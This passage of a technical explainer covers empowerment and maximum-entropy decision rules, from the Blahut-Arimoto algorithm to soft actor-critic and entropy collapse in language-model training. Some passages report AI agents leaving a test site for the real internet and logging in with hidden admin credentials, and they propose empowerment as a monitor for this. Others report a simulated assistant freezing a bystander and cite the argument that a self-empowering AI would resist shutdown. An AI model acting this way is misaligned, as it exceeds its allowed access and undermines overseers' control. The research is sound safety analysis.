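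Finding out how the switch is wired therefore raises empowerment. But maximizing empowerment doesn't always lead an agent to explore. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe an agent that knows little about its surroundings but has a lot of control where it is. A curious agent would explore, while one that maximizes empowerment would be content to stay. Salge et al. see the two motives as complementary.

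### Calculating empowerment

With chance involved, someone has to find the action probabilities that make mutual information as large as possible. Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto each published a method for this in 1972, and researchers now call it the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm:

1. Give every action the same probability.
2. Calculate the overall probability of each outcome, q(o) = Σ p(a) · p(o|a).
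3. Score each action by how much its own outcomes differ from that overall distribution, D(a) = Σ p(o|a) · log₂[p(o|a)/q(o)].
4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power D(a), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the average score and the highest score are nearly equal.

The average score is the mutual information for the current probabilities. The capacity always lies between the average score and the highest score, so the average underestimates the capacity by at most the difference between the two scores.

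For example, suppose the first of three buttons always lights a red lamp, the second always lights a green lamp, and the third lights one of the two at random. If the buttons start with equal probabilities, each lamp lights half the time. The first two buttons score 1 bit each and the third scores 0, for an average of 0.67 bits. Step 4 changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which raises the average to 0.8 bits. In the next two rounds, the random button's probability drops to 1/9 and then 1/17, and the average rises to 0.89 and then 0.94 bits. The average approaches 1 bit as the probability of the random button, which provides no control over the lamps, approaches 0.

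This method takes a lot of computation at long horizons. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) treat each sequence of *n* moves as a single action, so an agent with *N* possible moves has *Nⁿ* actions to consider. With five moves there are 3,125 sequences of length 5, about 9.8 million of length 10 and 95 trillion of length 20. Most of this computation is redundant on the open grid, where the 9.8 million sequences of length 10 lead to only 221 cells.

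One shortcut assumes that the agent's pushes are small and that their effects are proportional to their size. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* shows that, under these assumptions, the problem separates into independent directions of movement, and a standard formula gives the best way to divide a limited amount of effort among them. Empowerment is then high where small pushes have large effects, which helps explain why it is higher when the pole is upright. In the earlier example, deviations in the pole's angle doubled at each step near the top and halved near the bottom. If the agent chooses the two kicks and reads the final angle with an error of variance 1, the reading contains 1.29 bits of information about the kicks near the top and 0.58 bits near the bottom.

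For larger problems, researchers often settle for a lower bound. Belikov derives one from a model that looks at two successive states and guesses which action led from one to the other. With π(a|s) for the agent's policy and q(a|s,s′) for the model's guess,

E(s) ≥ I(A;S′|s) ≥ average of [log₂ q(a|s,s′) − log₂ π(a|s)]

For the unreliable switch, a perfect model assigns probability 0.9 to the action that matches the light, and the bound is the full 0.53 bits. An underconfident model that assigns 0.6 gives a bound of 0.20 bits, and an overconfident one that assigns 0.99 gives 0.32 bits. A bad model can therefore make the estimate of the agent's empowerment too low, but never too high. A policy that seldom tries some actions can also make it too low, because the first inequality becomes an equality only for the best policy. The method is popular because predicting the action is usually easier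 than predicting the whole next state. On a grid, for example, only one move leads from a cell to a given neighbor, but the next cell could be any of several.

### Moving to the most empowered state

The usual decision rule looks one step ahead and chooses the action that leads to the highest expected empowerment:

choose the action with the highest Σ p(s′|s,a) · E(s′)

The agent needn't carry out any of the possible action sequences used to calculate E(s′). It can be in a state with many options and never use one, unlike an agent that is rewarded for acting unpredictably.

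Klyubin and colleagues tested empowerment in a maze of 100 cells. In ten moves, an agent can reach about 23 cells from the least empowered position and 85 from the most empowered one. The most empowered cells also tend to have the shortest average distance to the rest of the maze, so they are good places to wait when the destination is unknown. Empowerment and average distance would diverge if the maze contained a predator, because a dead agent's actions all have the same effect and its empowerment is therefore zero. Salge and colleagues note that this gives an agent a natural aversion to death without being explicitly programmed to avoid it.

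Jung and colleagues calculated empowerment for a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers one passenger on a grid of 25 squares. Over three moves, empowerment ranged from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, equivalent to choosing among about 5 to 16 distinct results. The center scored higher than the corners. A square's score also rose when a passenger was waiting there, and the destination's score rose once the passenger was on board, because the taxi could pick up or deliver the passenger only at those squares. The taxi has to visit them to do its job, though the calculation included no reward for deliveries.

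The best-known test is the pole on a cart. In the 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues let the agent push the cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons. They considered all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes and recorded only the pole's final angle, sorted into 101 equal ranges. When the pole starts at rest, empowerment is highest at the upright position and falls to zero beyond a critical angle, where no sequence of pushes can affect how the pole ends up. An agent that followed the decision rule looked eleven steps ahead in total and kept the pole balanced without being told to.

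A pole that leans to one side while swinging quickly back toward the top has up to 0.07 bits more empowerment than an upright one. The agent can't reach those states by its own pushes, so it keeps the pole upright. The result is more modest than the one Wissner-Gross and Freer reported, because this pole starts near the top and can't rise again after falling onto the cart. It also depends on the designers' choice to have the agent sense the pole's angle, since an agent gains no empowerment from controlling what it can't sense, as the unseen box shows.

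### Plans made in advance and actions that react

An agent's control over future states can depend on its sequence of actions as well as on each action. Belikov describes a device that takes two successive inputs, each 0 or 1. It displays 0 after the first input and then displays whether the two inputs differed. If the agent chooses both at random, neither input alone gives any information about the next display, so the one-step values add up to zero. Together, the two inputs determine the final display, so the value for the sequence is 1 bit.

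The standard definition considers only action sequences that the agent fixes in advance, so it can underestimate the control of an agent that reacts to what it sees. Suppose a machine throws a ball left or right at random, and an agent sees the direction just in time to move. If the agent has to choose its move beforehand, it catches the ball half the time whatever it chooses, so its empowerment over whether it ends up with the ball is zero. If it can react, it can choose to catch or miss the ball, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment.

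But letting actions depend on observations can also make an agent appear to have control when it has none. In Belikov's example, a dealer repeatedly draws a random red or black card and adds it to a pile. A robot waves left for red and right for black, so anyone who later examines the pile can work out every wave. With ten cards, the mutual information between the robot's actions and the final state is therefore 10 bits, although the pile would be the same if the robot had stood still. The cards determine both the waves and the pile.

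Whether the robot earns a reward for copying the cards depends on how the formula measures the randomness of its actions. Belikov compares two versions, both of which add the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the robot's actions given the final state. The "marginal" version subtracts the logarithm of the sequence's probability averaged over all possible cards. Any particular sequence of ten waves has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so copying the cards earns 10 bits. The "causal" version instead subtracts the logarithm of each action's probability given what the robot has just seen. If the robot always copies the card, this probability is 1 and the reward is zero.

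The causal version isn't a mutual information, and it can be negative. For example, if the dealer removes each card after showing it, nothing on the table shows how the robot waved, and copying lowers the robot's reward by 1 bit per card. If the robot has a notebook, both versions give the highest reward for filling it with random symbols. This reward correctly measures the robot's control over the notebook, even though a notebook full of random symbols is useless.

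Another option is to have the agent pick a plan at the start, such as "catch the ball" or "miss the ball", and measure how well the final state reveals the plan. The plan can include reactions, so the ball-catcher gets 1 bit. The waving robot gets 0 bits, because the pile of cards doesn't depend on its plan. Klyubin and colleagues' original definition also gives the robot 0 bits, because it assumes that the agent picks its actions at random, independently of everything else, including the cards.

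The notebook is one of many toys that can trap an agent. A dial with 1,024 distinguishable settings provides 10 bits of empowerment in a single move, far more than five steps across an open grid. Belikov compares an agent that can't leave such a toy to a person hooked on a computer game. Two agents can fall into a similar trap by exchanging arbitrary messages that each get a predictable reply. Belikov doubts that changing the agent's reward can solve this and suggests making energy scarce instead. If a tired agent's movements become noisy, its empowerment falls, so it has a reason to leave the toy and recharge, though it could return to the toy straight afterward.

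### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it act, for instance by clicking links or typing into forms. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether empowerment could measure the ability of such agents without a separate score for every task. They used "effective empowerment", which is the mutual information between actions and later states under the policy the agent follows. It can't exceed empowerment itself, and it is low for an agent that has many options but doesn't know how to use them.

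Song and colleagues' method converts each page of text into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar lists. It then trains two networks to pick out the true later state from a set of decoys. Only one network is given the agent's action, and the difference between their scores estimates how much the action affects the later state. In two text-based puzzles where the researchers could calculate the correct values directly, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values.

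Higher empowerment generally went with greater success. When the researchers removed the instruction to reason before acting, effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on a grid puzzle and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits on the Tower of Hanoi, and the agents also earned less reward. The researchers also tested four models, all much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, on copies of real websites. The rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the four sites. Empowerment and reward were not clearly related on the fourth, a shopping site, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on getting to the right page.

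The study also compared empowerment with the entropy of the states visited. On a set of customer-service tasks, empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.71 with reward, while entropy had one of −0.71. The better models made fewer distinct requests, so they scored lower on variety. The gap was smaller on the websites, where empowerment had a correlation of 0.39 pooled over all four sites, and measures of variety had correlations of at most 0.16.

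Some results have the same problem as the dial. One model scored well on a copy of the forum Reddit partly because it left the test site in 40 percent of its attempts and browsed the real internet. On the hardest customer-service tasks, where every model failed more than 90 percent of the time, the smallest models scored highest. They kept inventing invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message, so they controlled which error appeared without getting any closer to completing the task.

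Song and colleagues also suggest using empowerment as an alarm. They hid the login details for a shop's administration panel on one of its web pages, and an agent found them and logged in during 137 of 182 attempts. Entering valid details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, but the estimate can.) The estimator was given no information that logging in was important. Such a monitor might flag an agent that is gaining access to something it shouldn't have, though the experiment tested only one type of login.

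### Assistants that empower their users

An assistant can also try to raise someone else's empowerment. This is attractive because the assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied this idea in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* to programs that suggest code as a person types. These programs often start well but keep writing past a point where the programmer had a decision to make. The researchers trained theirs to write the predictable parts and stop there.

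One coding assistant was trained on 4,138 programming problems with written solutions, each cut at a random point. A language model estimated how likely each possible continuation was, and the assistant learned to suggest the longest stretch of the actual solution whose total probability stayed above a threshold. This relates to empowerment because an agent's control can't exceed the entropy of its choices, so choosing an easily predicted next word gives the programmer very little influence.

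A programmer's choice of variable name may be very hard to predict but make no difference to what the program does. Ellis and colleagues call their estimate of empowerment a rough approximation. It rewards the assistant for leaving unpredictable choices to the programmer, whether or not those choices matter.

In simulations, another language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. Training the assistant for empowerment raised the programmer's success rate by an average of 192 percent compared with ordinary training on the same solutions. Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which, and fourteen preferred the one trained for empowerment. Participants accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, versus 6.2 percent of the other's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted.

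The comparison model in this study was untrained and limited to 20 tokens (short pieces of text) per suggestion. It made about 333 suggestions per person, averaging 82 characters, while the trained assistant made 208, averaging 44. People may have preferred the trained assistant simply because it interrupted them less. The simulations are better evidence on this point, because the empowerment method also beat models trained to give short suggestions.

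### When one agent's control reduces another's

One agent's free choice of actions can add noise that reduces another agent's control. Suppose two people have switches for the same hallway light, and flipping either one changes it. If one person leaves their switch alone, the other has 1 bit of control over the light. If the first person flips theirs at random, the other's control drops to zero.

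In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this with three simulated agents on a grid of 25 squares. A user and a bystander each try to reach their own goals, and boxes block their way. An assistant moves the boxes to help the user. The researchers trained one version of the assistant to maximize the user's empowerment over three steps and another to work out the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less empowerment than it would have with an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

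| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistant harmed the bystander partly by getting in the way, for example by staying on the bystander's goal, and partly by neglect. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because freeing it didn't help the user.

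The largest difference is in the last row. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment assuming that the bystander moves at random, so it planned around those movements. The 27 percent figure may also make the result look better than it is, because a random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so, which makes it easy to beat.

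The researchers added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52 percent of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The combined objective also requires someone to decide how much each person's control should count, because information theory doesn't determine those weights.

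### Is control worth having for its own sake?

Jacob Cannell makes the broadest case for empowerment as a goal in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a 2022 essay on LessWrong. He argues that because control is useful for almost any goal, an AI system that worked to increase humanity's empowerment would help people get what they want, without its designers first having to specify human values. Salge and colleagues make a similar point by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people say yes even when they have no wine to open, because they like to be prepared, which is also the reason for Kreps's hotel guest to want a full menu.

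This argument works best when nobody knows which goal will matter. For example, a prize might appear on a random square in a room of 11 by 11 squares and vanish after five moves. An agent waiting in the center can reach 61 of the 121 squares before then, so it has a 50 percent chance of getting the prize. An agent in a corner can reach only 21, so its chance is 17 percent. Song and colleagues cite a similar general result, that effective empowerment is a lower bound on average reward if rewards are spread evenly over the possible states.

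Now suppose the prize appears in one corner nine times in ten and is otherwise equally likely to be on any other square. An agent waiting in that corner gets it 92 percent of the time, while an agent in the center gets it 5 percent of the time, even though the center still has 1.54 bits more empowerment. Control is a means to other ends, and the more an agent knows about its ends, the less it should give up for control it won't use. Song and colleagues observe that one strong job offer can be worth more in a salary negotiation than several poor ones. Klyubin and colleagues' title is consistent with this, since it recommends empowerment only when all else is equal.

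The same difficulty affects an assistant that looks after someone else's options. People often give up options on purpose, by marrying, moving abroad or spending their savings on a house. An assistant that judged its success only by how many futures its user could still reach might discourage all of these. A longer horizon would help in some cases, because a house also makes new things possible, but it wouldn't when a person wants the commitment itself.

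It also matters a lot whose empowerment the system maximizes. Ellis and colleagues warn that an assistant trained to increase its own empowerment would seek power in general. It would have a reason to resist being switched off, since that would reduce its empowerment to zero, and to avoid or restrain people who behave unpredictably, since they would be a source of noise. Cannell proposes maximizing humanity's empowerment instead, which removes the direct incentive for the assistant to increase its own. But people's control often conflicts, as it does for the two people with one hallway light, and Yang and colleagues' assistants reduced a bystander's control even in a world of 25 squares.

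## Choice rules that maximize the entropy of the agent's own actions

An agent that maximizes empowerment needn't act at random, but other rules make an agent randomize. Under these rules, the agent maximizes its expected utility plus a bonus for policy entropy, which is the entropy of its own choice of action in a given situation. Researchers use them to train robots, to infer people's goals from their behavior and, with less success, to train language models. Both these rules and an older principle about beliefs are called "maximum entropy".

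### Two principles with one name

In 1957, the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed that someone who knows only a few facts about a quantity should adopt the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the facts. Suppose a baker knows that each customer buys 0, 1 or 2 loaves, and that the average is 1.5. Of the many distributions with this average, the one with the highest entropy gives 0, 1 and 2 loaves probabilities of 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. Its entropy is 1.30 bits.

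The usual defense is that this distribution assumes the least. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, develop a more precise defense, which they trace to work by Topsøe in 1979. It uses a game in which a forecaster states probabilities, Nature reveals the outcome, and the forecaster loses the logarithm of one over the probability given to that outcome. With the baker's forecast, the loss when a customer buys x loaves is 3.105 − 1.203x bits. The expected loss therefore depends only on the average number of loaves, so it is 1.30 bits for any true distribution with an average of 1.5.

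Every other forecast has a higher worst-case expected loss, so the maximum-entropy forecast is the safest for a forecaster scored by this logarithmic rule. For example, a forecast of 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55 also has an average of 1.5, but its expected loss is 1.73 bits if customers never buy exactly one loaf. Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether people should follow Jaynes's principle. They warn that worst-case reasoning has its own problems, and that the principle can conflict with the standard Bayesian way of revising probabilities.

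Jaynes's principle is about what to believe and gives no reason to prefer actions with uncertain results. A baker who follows it can still bake the same number of loaves every morning. The choice rules in the rest of this section make the action itself random.

### Deriving the softmax rule

Let U(a) be the expected utility of action *a*, and let the policy π give it the probability π(a). A maximum-entropy choice rule selects the policy that maximizes

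F(π) = Σ π(a) · U(a) + α · H(π)

The temperature α is the utility of one nat of policy entropy. The best policy is the softmax rule:

π\*(a) = exp(U(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(U(b)/α) over all actions b

To see why, take the logarithm of the softmax rule, which gives U(a) = α ln π\*(a) + α ln Z. Substituting this into F gives

F(π) = α ln Z − α Σ π(a) · ln[π(a)/π\*(a)]

The first term is the same for every policy. The sum in the second term is the relative entropy between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so F is highest when π = π\*.

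With two actions worth 1 and 0, an agent with a temperature of 1 chooses the better action with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.73. Its expected utility is 0.73 and its policy entropy is 0.58 nats, for a total of 1.31. Always choosing the better action would give a total of 1. At a temperature of 0.25, the agent chooses the better action with probability 0.98. As the temperature approaches zero, the agent always picks the best action, and as the temperature rises without limit, it picks all actions equally often.

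Under the softmax rule, multiplying every utility by four has the same effect as dividing the temperature by four. In ordinary expected utility theory, this rescaling would not change the choice. The softmax rule also depends on how the designer lists the actions. At a temperature of 1, listing the worse action twice under different names lowers the probability of the better one from 0.73 to 0.58.

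### Reasons for choosing at random

At a temperature of 1, this agent takes 0 over 1 in more than a quarter of its choices between the two. Defenders of the rule need to explain what the agent gains in return.

One answer is that finding the best action takes time and effort. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (Ortega and Braun, 2010) treats an agent's probabilities as a sign of its preferences, so that a more probable event has a higher utility. It also requires utilities to add up. For example, apart from a constant, the utility of coffee and a croissant is the utility of coffee plus the utility of a croissant for someone who already has coffee. Since the probabilities of successive events multiply while their utilities add, utility must be a constant plus a multiple of the logarithm of probability. Solving for probability gives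 the softmax rule.

Ortega and Braun then penalize the agent for departing from its existing habits. The penalty is α times the relative entropy between the new policy and the old one, so each action's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(U(a)/α). Suppose someone who drinks tea nine mornings in ten discovers that coffee is worth 1 unit more. With α = 1, the probability of coffee rises from 10 to 23 percent. With α = 0.25, the penalty is smaller and the probability rises to 86 percent. The agent randomizes because its resources are limited, not because it wants to be random. This may describe hurried people fairly well, but it gives no reason to randomize to an agent that already knows which action is better and can take it without using extra resources.

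Exploration is a more common reason in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) argues that an entropy bonus makes a learner explore more widely while giving up on clearly bad actions. At a temperature of 1, for example, an action that is 5 units worse than the only alternative is chosen 0.7 percent of the time. But maximizing policy entropy doesn't favor the actions that yield the most information. The fair coin and the trick coin from earlier have the same expected payoff for a single toss, so a softmax rule applied to that payoff picks each coin half the time, although only the trick coin is worth testing. The agent also keeps randomizing after it has nothing left to learn, unless someone lowers the temperature.

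Haarnoja and colleagues also cite earlier work by Brian Ziebart for the claim that maximum-entropy policies are more robust to errors in the agent's model of the world. A robot that has practiced two good routes to its charger can still get there if a box blocks one of them. That is a good reason to learn both routes, but a weaker reason to choose between them at random when the robot can see that one is shorter.

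Unpredictability is more clearly useful against an opponent. Suppose a smuggler hides goods at A or B, and an inspector can search one place. The smuggler loses 1 if the inspector finds the goods at A and 3 if the inspector finds them at B, because B also contains other valuables. If the smuggler tosses a fair coin, the inspector will search B and the smuggler's expected loss is 1.5. Hiding the goods at A three times in four reduces this to 0.75 wherever the inspector looks. This better policy has 0.81 bits of entropy and the coin toss has 1 bit, so maximizing entropy would double the smuggler's expected loss.

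Grünwald and Dawid's generalization of entropy applies here. Like Bickford Smith and colleagues' definition of uncertainty, it is the lowest expected loss an agent can achieve, so it depends on the loss function. With the inspector's losses (counting a find as a negative loss), it is highest when the goods are at A three-quarters of the time. An agent facing an opponent should therefore maximize Shannon entropy only if the opponent's losses are logarithmic, or if a symmetry in the game leads to the same answer, as in rock paper scissors.

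### The proposal to minimize entropy

An agent that must sometimes try inferior actions may still want to randomize as little as possible. *Adaptive Decision Making via Entropy Minimization* (Allahverdyan, Galstyan and colleagues, 2018) studies an agent that gives up a fixed amount of expected utility to explore and never gives a worse action a higher probability than a better one. Among policies that meet both conditions, the agent chooses the one with the lowest entropy, which Allahverdyan and colleagues interpret as aversion to risk. The table compares this policy with the maximum-entropy one for three actions when the average cost must be 0.2.

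| Costs of the three actions | Probabilities with minimum entropy | Probabilities with maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 1 | 0.64, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.44, 0.40, 0.16 |
| 0, 0.9, 1 | 0.78, 0.22, 0 | 0.79, 0.12, 0.09 |

In the first row, the entropy minimizer favors the lowest-cost action and treats the other two alike. Reinforcement learning researchers already use this pattern and call it "epsilon-greedy". In the second row, the entropy minimizer picks the less costly of two bad actions and never takes the costliest, while the maximizer barely distinguishes between the two. Allahverdyan and colleagues see rudimentary intelligence in both patterns.

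The minimizer can also behave erratically, because several different policies may have nearly the same entropy. With costs of 0, 0.33 and 1, it takes the costliest action 11 percent of the time when the average cost is just under 0.15. Just above 0.15 it stops taking that action, and above about 0.18 it returns to its earlier pattern. Allahverdyan and colleagues compare the sudden narrowing to cognitive dissonance, in which people who have invested more in a cause consider fewer alternatives. They offer the model at best as a description of behavior. It would be odd advice, since an agent that can accept a higher average cost in order to explore has no obvious reason to rule an option out. Like the softmax rule, it also doesn't account for how much the agent would learn from each action.

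### Why the entropy of whole paths can mislead

When a decision has uncertain consequences, "maximum entropy" can also refer to the entropy of the whole path, which includes the outcomes that follow the agent's actions. Suppose one action leads to a certain outcome with utility 1, and another leads to one of eight equally likely outcomes, each with utility 0. An agent that maximizes expected utility plus α times path entropy gives each action a weight of exp(U(a)/α + H(O|a)), where U(a) is the action's expected utility and H(O|a) is the entropy of its outcomes in nats. When α is 1, the action with the certain outcome has a weight of e, and the other has a weight of 8.

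| Entropy rewarded | Probability of the noisy action at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path | 8/(8 + e) = 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Agent's own choice only | 1/(1 + e) = 0.27 | 0.02 |

The noisy action gives one unit less reward, but its outcome entropy of ln 8 = 2.08 nats more than makes up for this, even though the agent neither learns from the noise nor controls it. If the entropy bonus includes only the policy entropy, the probability of the higher-reward action returns to 0.73.

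Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that path entropy always divides in this way into the entropy of the agent's choices and the entropy of the world's responses. The correction is due to Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. Their causal entropy adds up the entropies of the agent's successive actions, each conditioned only on what the agent has seen and done so far:

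H(A‖S) = Σ H(Aₜ | S₁ … Sₜ, A₁ … Aₜ₋₁)

The best policy then follows from two equations, which the agent solves backward from the last step. With r(s,a) for the immediate reward, they are

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ p(s′|s,a) · V(s′)

V(s) = α ln Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

The first equation takes an ordinary average over the environment's possible responses, and the second takes a softened maximum over the agent's possible actions. Only the second adds an entropy bonus. In the example, the eight outcomes average to Q = 0, the same as a single certain outcome worth 0. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the correction as removing the "bonus entropy" that comes from the environment's own randomness.

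Ziebart and colleagues wanted to infer an agent's goals from its behavior, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. Many different goals can explain the same behavior, and people make mistakes that no goal would explain. In one test, the researchers simulated a hovering helicopter and recorded five flights, made imperfect by adding noise to a good controller's actions. An older method that looked for a goal under which the flights were optimal led to a poor controller, because no such goal existed. The causal-entropy method led to a controller that performed at least as well as the recorded flights, and often better.

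They also extended the worst-case guarantee for Jaynes's principle to this setting. If an observer knows how the world responds to actions and knows certain averages of the agent's behavior, the causal-entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case logarithmic loss for predicting each action from what came before. The two principles that share a name therefore lead to the same formula here, but the guarantee supports softmax only as an observer's cautious forecast of someone else's choices, not as a way to make one's own. The method is still used for this purpose. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), for instance, applies it to large populations of interacting agents.

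Ignoring the difference between choice and chance can also make an observer too optimistic. Gleave and Toyer describe a traveler who can take a safe path to a goal with a reward of 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise gives a reward of −100. An older formula weights each path by its probability under the world's dynamics times the exponential of its reward. Without discounting, the successful shortcut gets half the weight of the safe path, and the failed one gets almost none. An observer using this formula would expect travelers to take the shortcut one time in three and almost always succeed. The causal version averages the shortcut's two rewards to −49.5 and predicts that almost nobody takes the shortcut.

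Causal entropy removes the bonus for noise but keeps the bonus for the agent's own future randomness. Suppose the second action leads to eight doors, and the agent chooses which to open. Every door is worth 0, and they may all open into the same room. At a temperature of 1, the second equation gives the position in front of the doors a value of ln 8 = 2.08, so the agent again gives up the certain reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The maximum occupancy principle goes further and makes path entropy the only goal, but an agent that is supposed to earn a reward can lose a lot of it this way.

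### Soft actor-critic

Haarnoja and colleagues' soft actor-critic is the best-known learning method based on policy entropy. It trains two kinds of neural network, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how good they are. The critic's estimate Q(s,a) includes the entropy bonuses the agent expects to collect later. The method repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts and stores what happened, so that it can learn from the same experience many times.
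2. The critic moves its estimate of Q(s,a) toward r + γ[Q(s′,a′) − α ln π(a′|s′)], where a′ is an action drawn from the current policy in the next state and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less.
3. The actor moves its policy toward the softmax of the critic's estimates.
4. The program adjusts the temperature so that the average policy entropy stays near a target.

The term −α ln π(a′|s′) is the temperature times the surprise of the next action, and its average is the entropy bonus. If the critic and actor steps were exact, repeating them in a problem with finitely many states and actions would lead to the best maximum-entropy policy. For continuous actions, such as a motor's torque, the actor usually searches a simple family of policies, such as bell curves, for the one closest to the softmax.

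Haarnoja and colleagues added the fourth step because the original version was very sensitive to temperature. A reward measured in different units needed a different temperature, and a poorly chosen one could ruin learning. With automatic tuning, they trained a real four-legged robot to walk and a robotic hand to manipulate objects, and their algorithm outperformed the leading methods of 2018 on a range of simulated tasks. Others still build on the method. For example, *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) proposes a constraint on the entropy of whole trajectories.

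### Tasks that need precision

Soft actor-critic does well on standard tests but is not the usual choice for real robots. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) notes that most recent work on robot control uses methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which doesn't count future policy entropy as part of an action's value. The paper traces some of soft actor-critic's failures to the entropy bonus.

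In their simplest example, an agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In either state, the agent picks a second number from the same range. In the good state, it earns 1 if the second number is within 0.1 of zero and loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state, it always loses 1. The best plan is to go to the good state and pick a number close to zero.

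At a temperature of 1, a maximum-entropy agent that reaches the good state almost always picks a number in the narrow range and earns 1. In the bad state, it can pick any number from a range ten times as wide, which gives it ln 10 = 2.30 nats more entropy. That outweighs the 2 units of reward it gives up, so the softmax rule leads to the bad state with a probability of about 0.58. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, soft actor-critic, restricted to a bell curve, centered its first choice in the middle of the half that leads to the bad state, while PPO learned to go to the good state.

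More training wouldn't fix this failure, because the bad state scores higher on the measure the agent maximizes. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding states to any task with continuous actions can make the maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst policy in the original task, without changing the truly best policy. This shows how large the gap can be, but not how often it arises in practice.

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, soft actor-critic did worse than PPO on three simulated tasks with realistic dynamics: steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a four-rotor drone and controlling a four-legged robot. At one point, the vehicle had to steer and brake to stay on the path. The soft actor-critic policy did neither, because it would still be able to act in many different ways after leaving the path. When Zhang and colleagues estimated values from the same stored experience without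 the entropy bonus, the correct action had the highest value.

Soft actor-critic did better than PPO on the other three tasks, which were balancing a two-link arm, getting around a wall to reach a goal, and hopping on one leg. The entropy bonus seems to have kept it from getting stuck on a mediocre solution in all three. For example, the hopping robot leaned forward, which was risky and had a lower estimated value than standing still at the time, but later led to higher rewards. The way the entropy bonus distorts values can therefore help an agent find a good policy, but it can also prevent the agent from keeping one.

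To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues trained soft actor-critic with two sets of value estimates, one with the entropy bonus and one without. When the two disagreed strongly, the agent used the estimates without the bonus. This mostly corrected the behavior of the vehicle and the drone. They don't recommend it as a practical method, because comparing the estimates across all possible actions becomes unrealistic when there are many dimensions. Reducing the bonus may also reduce its benefits, they add. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (2025) argues more broadly that adding entropy to the objective changes the goal and can lower performance.

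### Training language models to reason

A language model writes by choosing one token after another, so its policy entropy measures how widely it spreads probability over its vocabulary. Developers train models to reason by rewarding answers that a program can verify as correct, such as solutions to math problems. During this training, the entropy often falls to a very low level, which researchers call entropy collapse. The model then produces much the same answer each time and may stop discovering better ones.

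*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports little gain from an entropy bonus, which might seem the obvious remedy. In some math tasks, changing the size of the bonus made no difference to accuracy. The paper attributes this to the enormous number of possible responses a language model has, very few of which are good. Suppose a softmax rule chooses among 100,000 tokens, one worth 1 and the rest worth 0. At a temperature of 0.25, which gave the better of two actions a probability of 98 percent, the good token has a probability of only 0.05 percent. Raising that to 98 percent would require lowering the temperature to about 0.065. The paper's method calculates entropy over a smaller set of tokens and adjusts the weight of the bonus during training.

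High entropy may also be more a sign of healthy training than a cause of it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models whose entropy collapses more severely are also more poorly calibrated, meaning their confidence is a worse guide to whether they are right. It also finds that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, so learning to reason doesn't require collapse. The main cause of collapse is training on tokens from answers that did better than average, which makes those tokens still more likely. The correlation with calibration doesn't show that forcing entropy back up would fix a model's confidence.

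Making the model's choices more random during training isn't enough either. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that a higher sampling temperature delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. It also finds that a method giving extra weight to high-entropy tokens often fails, because the extra learning makes their entropy change faster.

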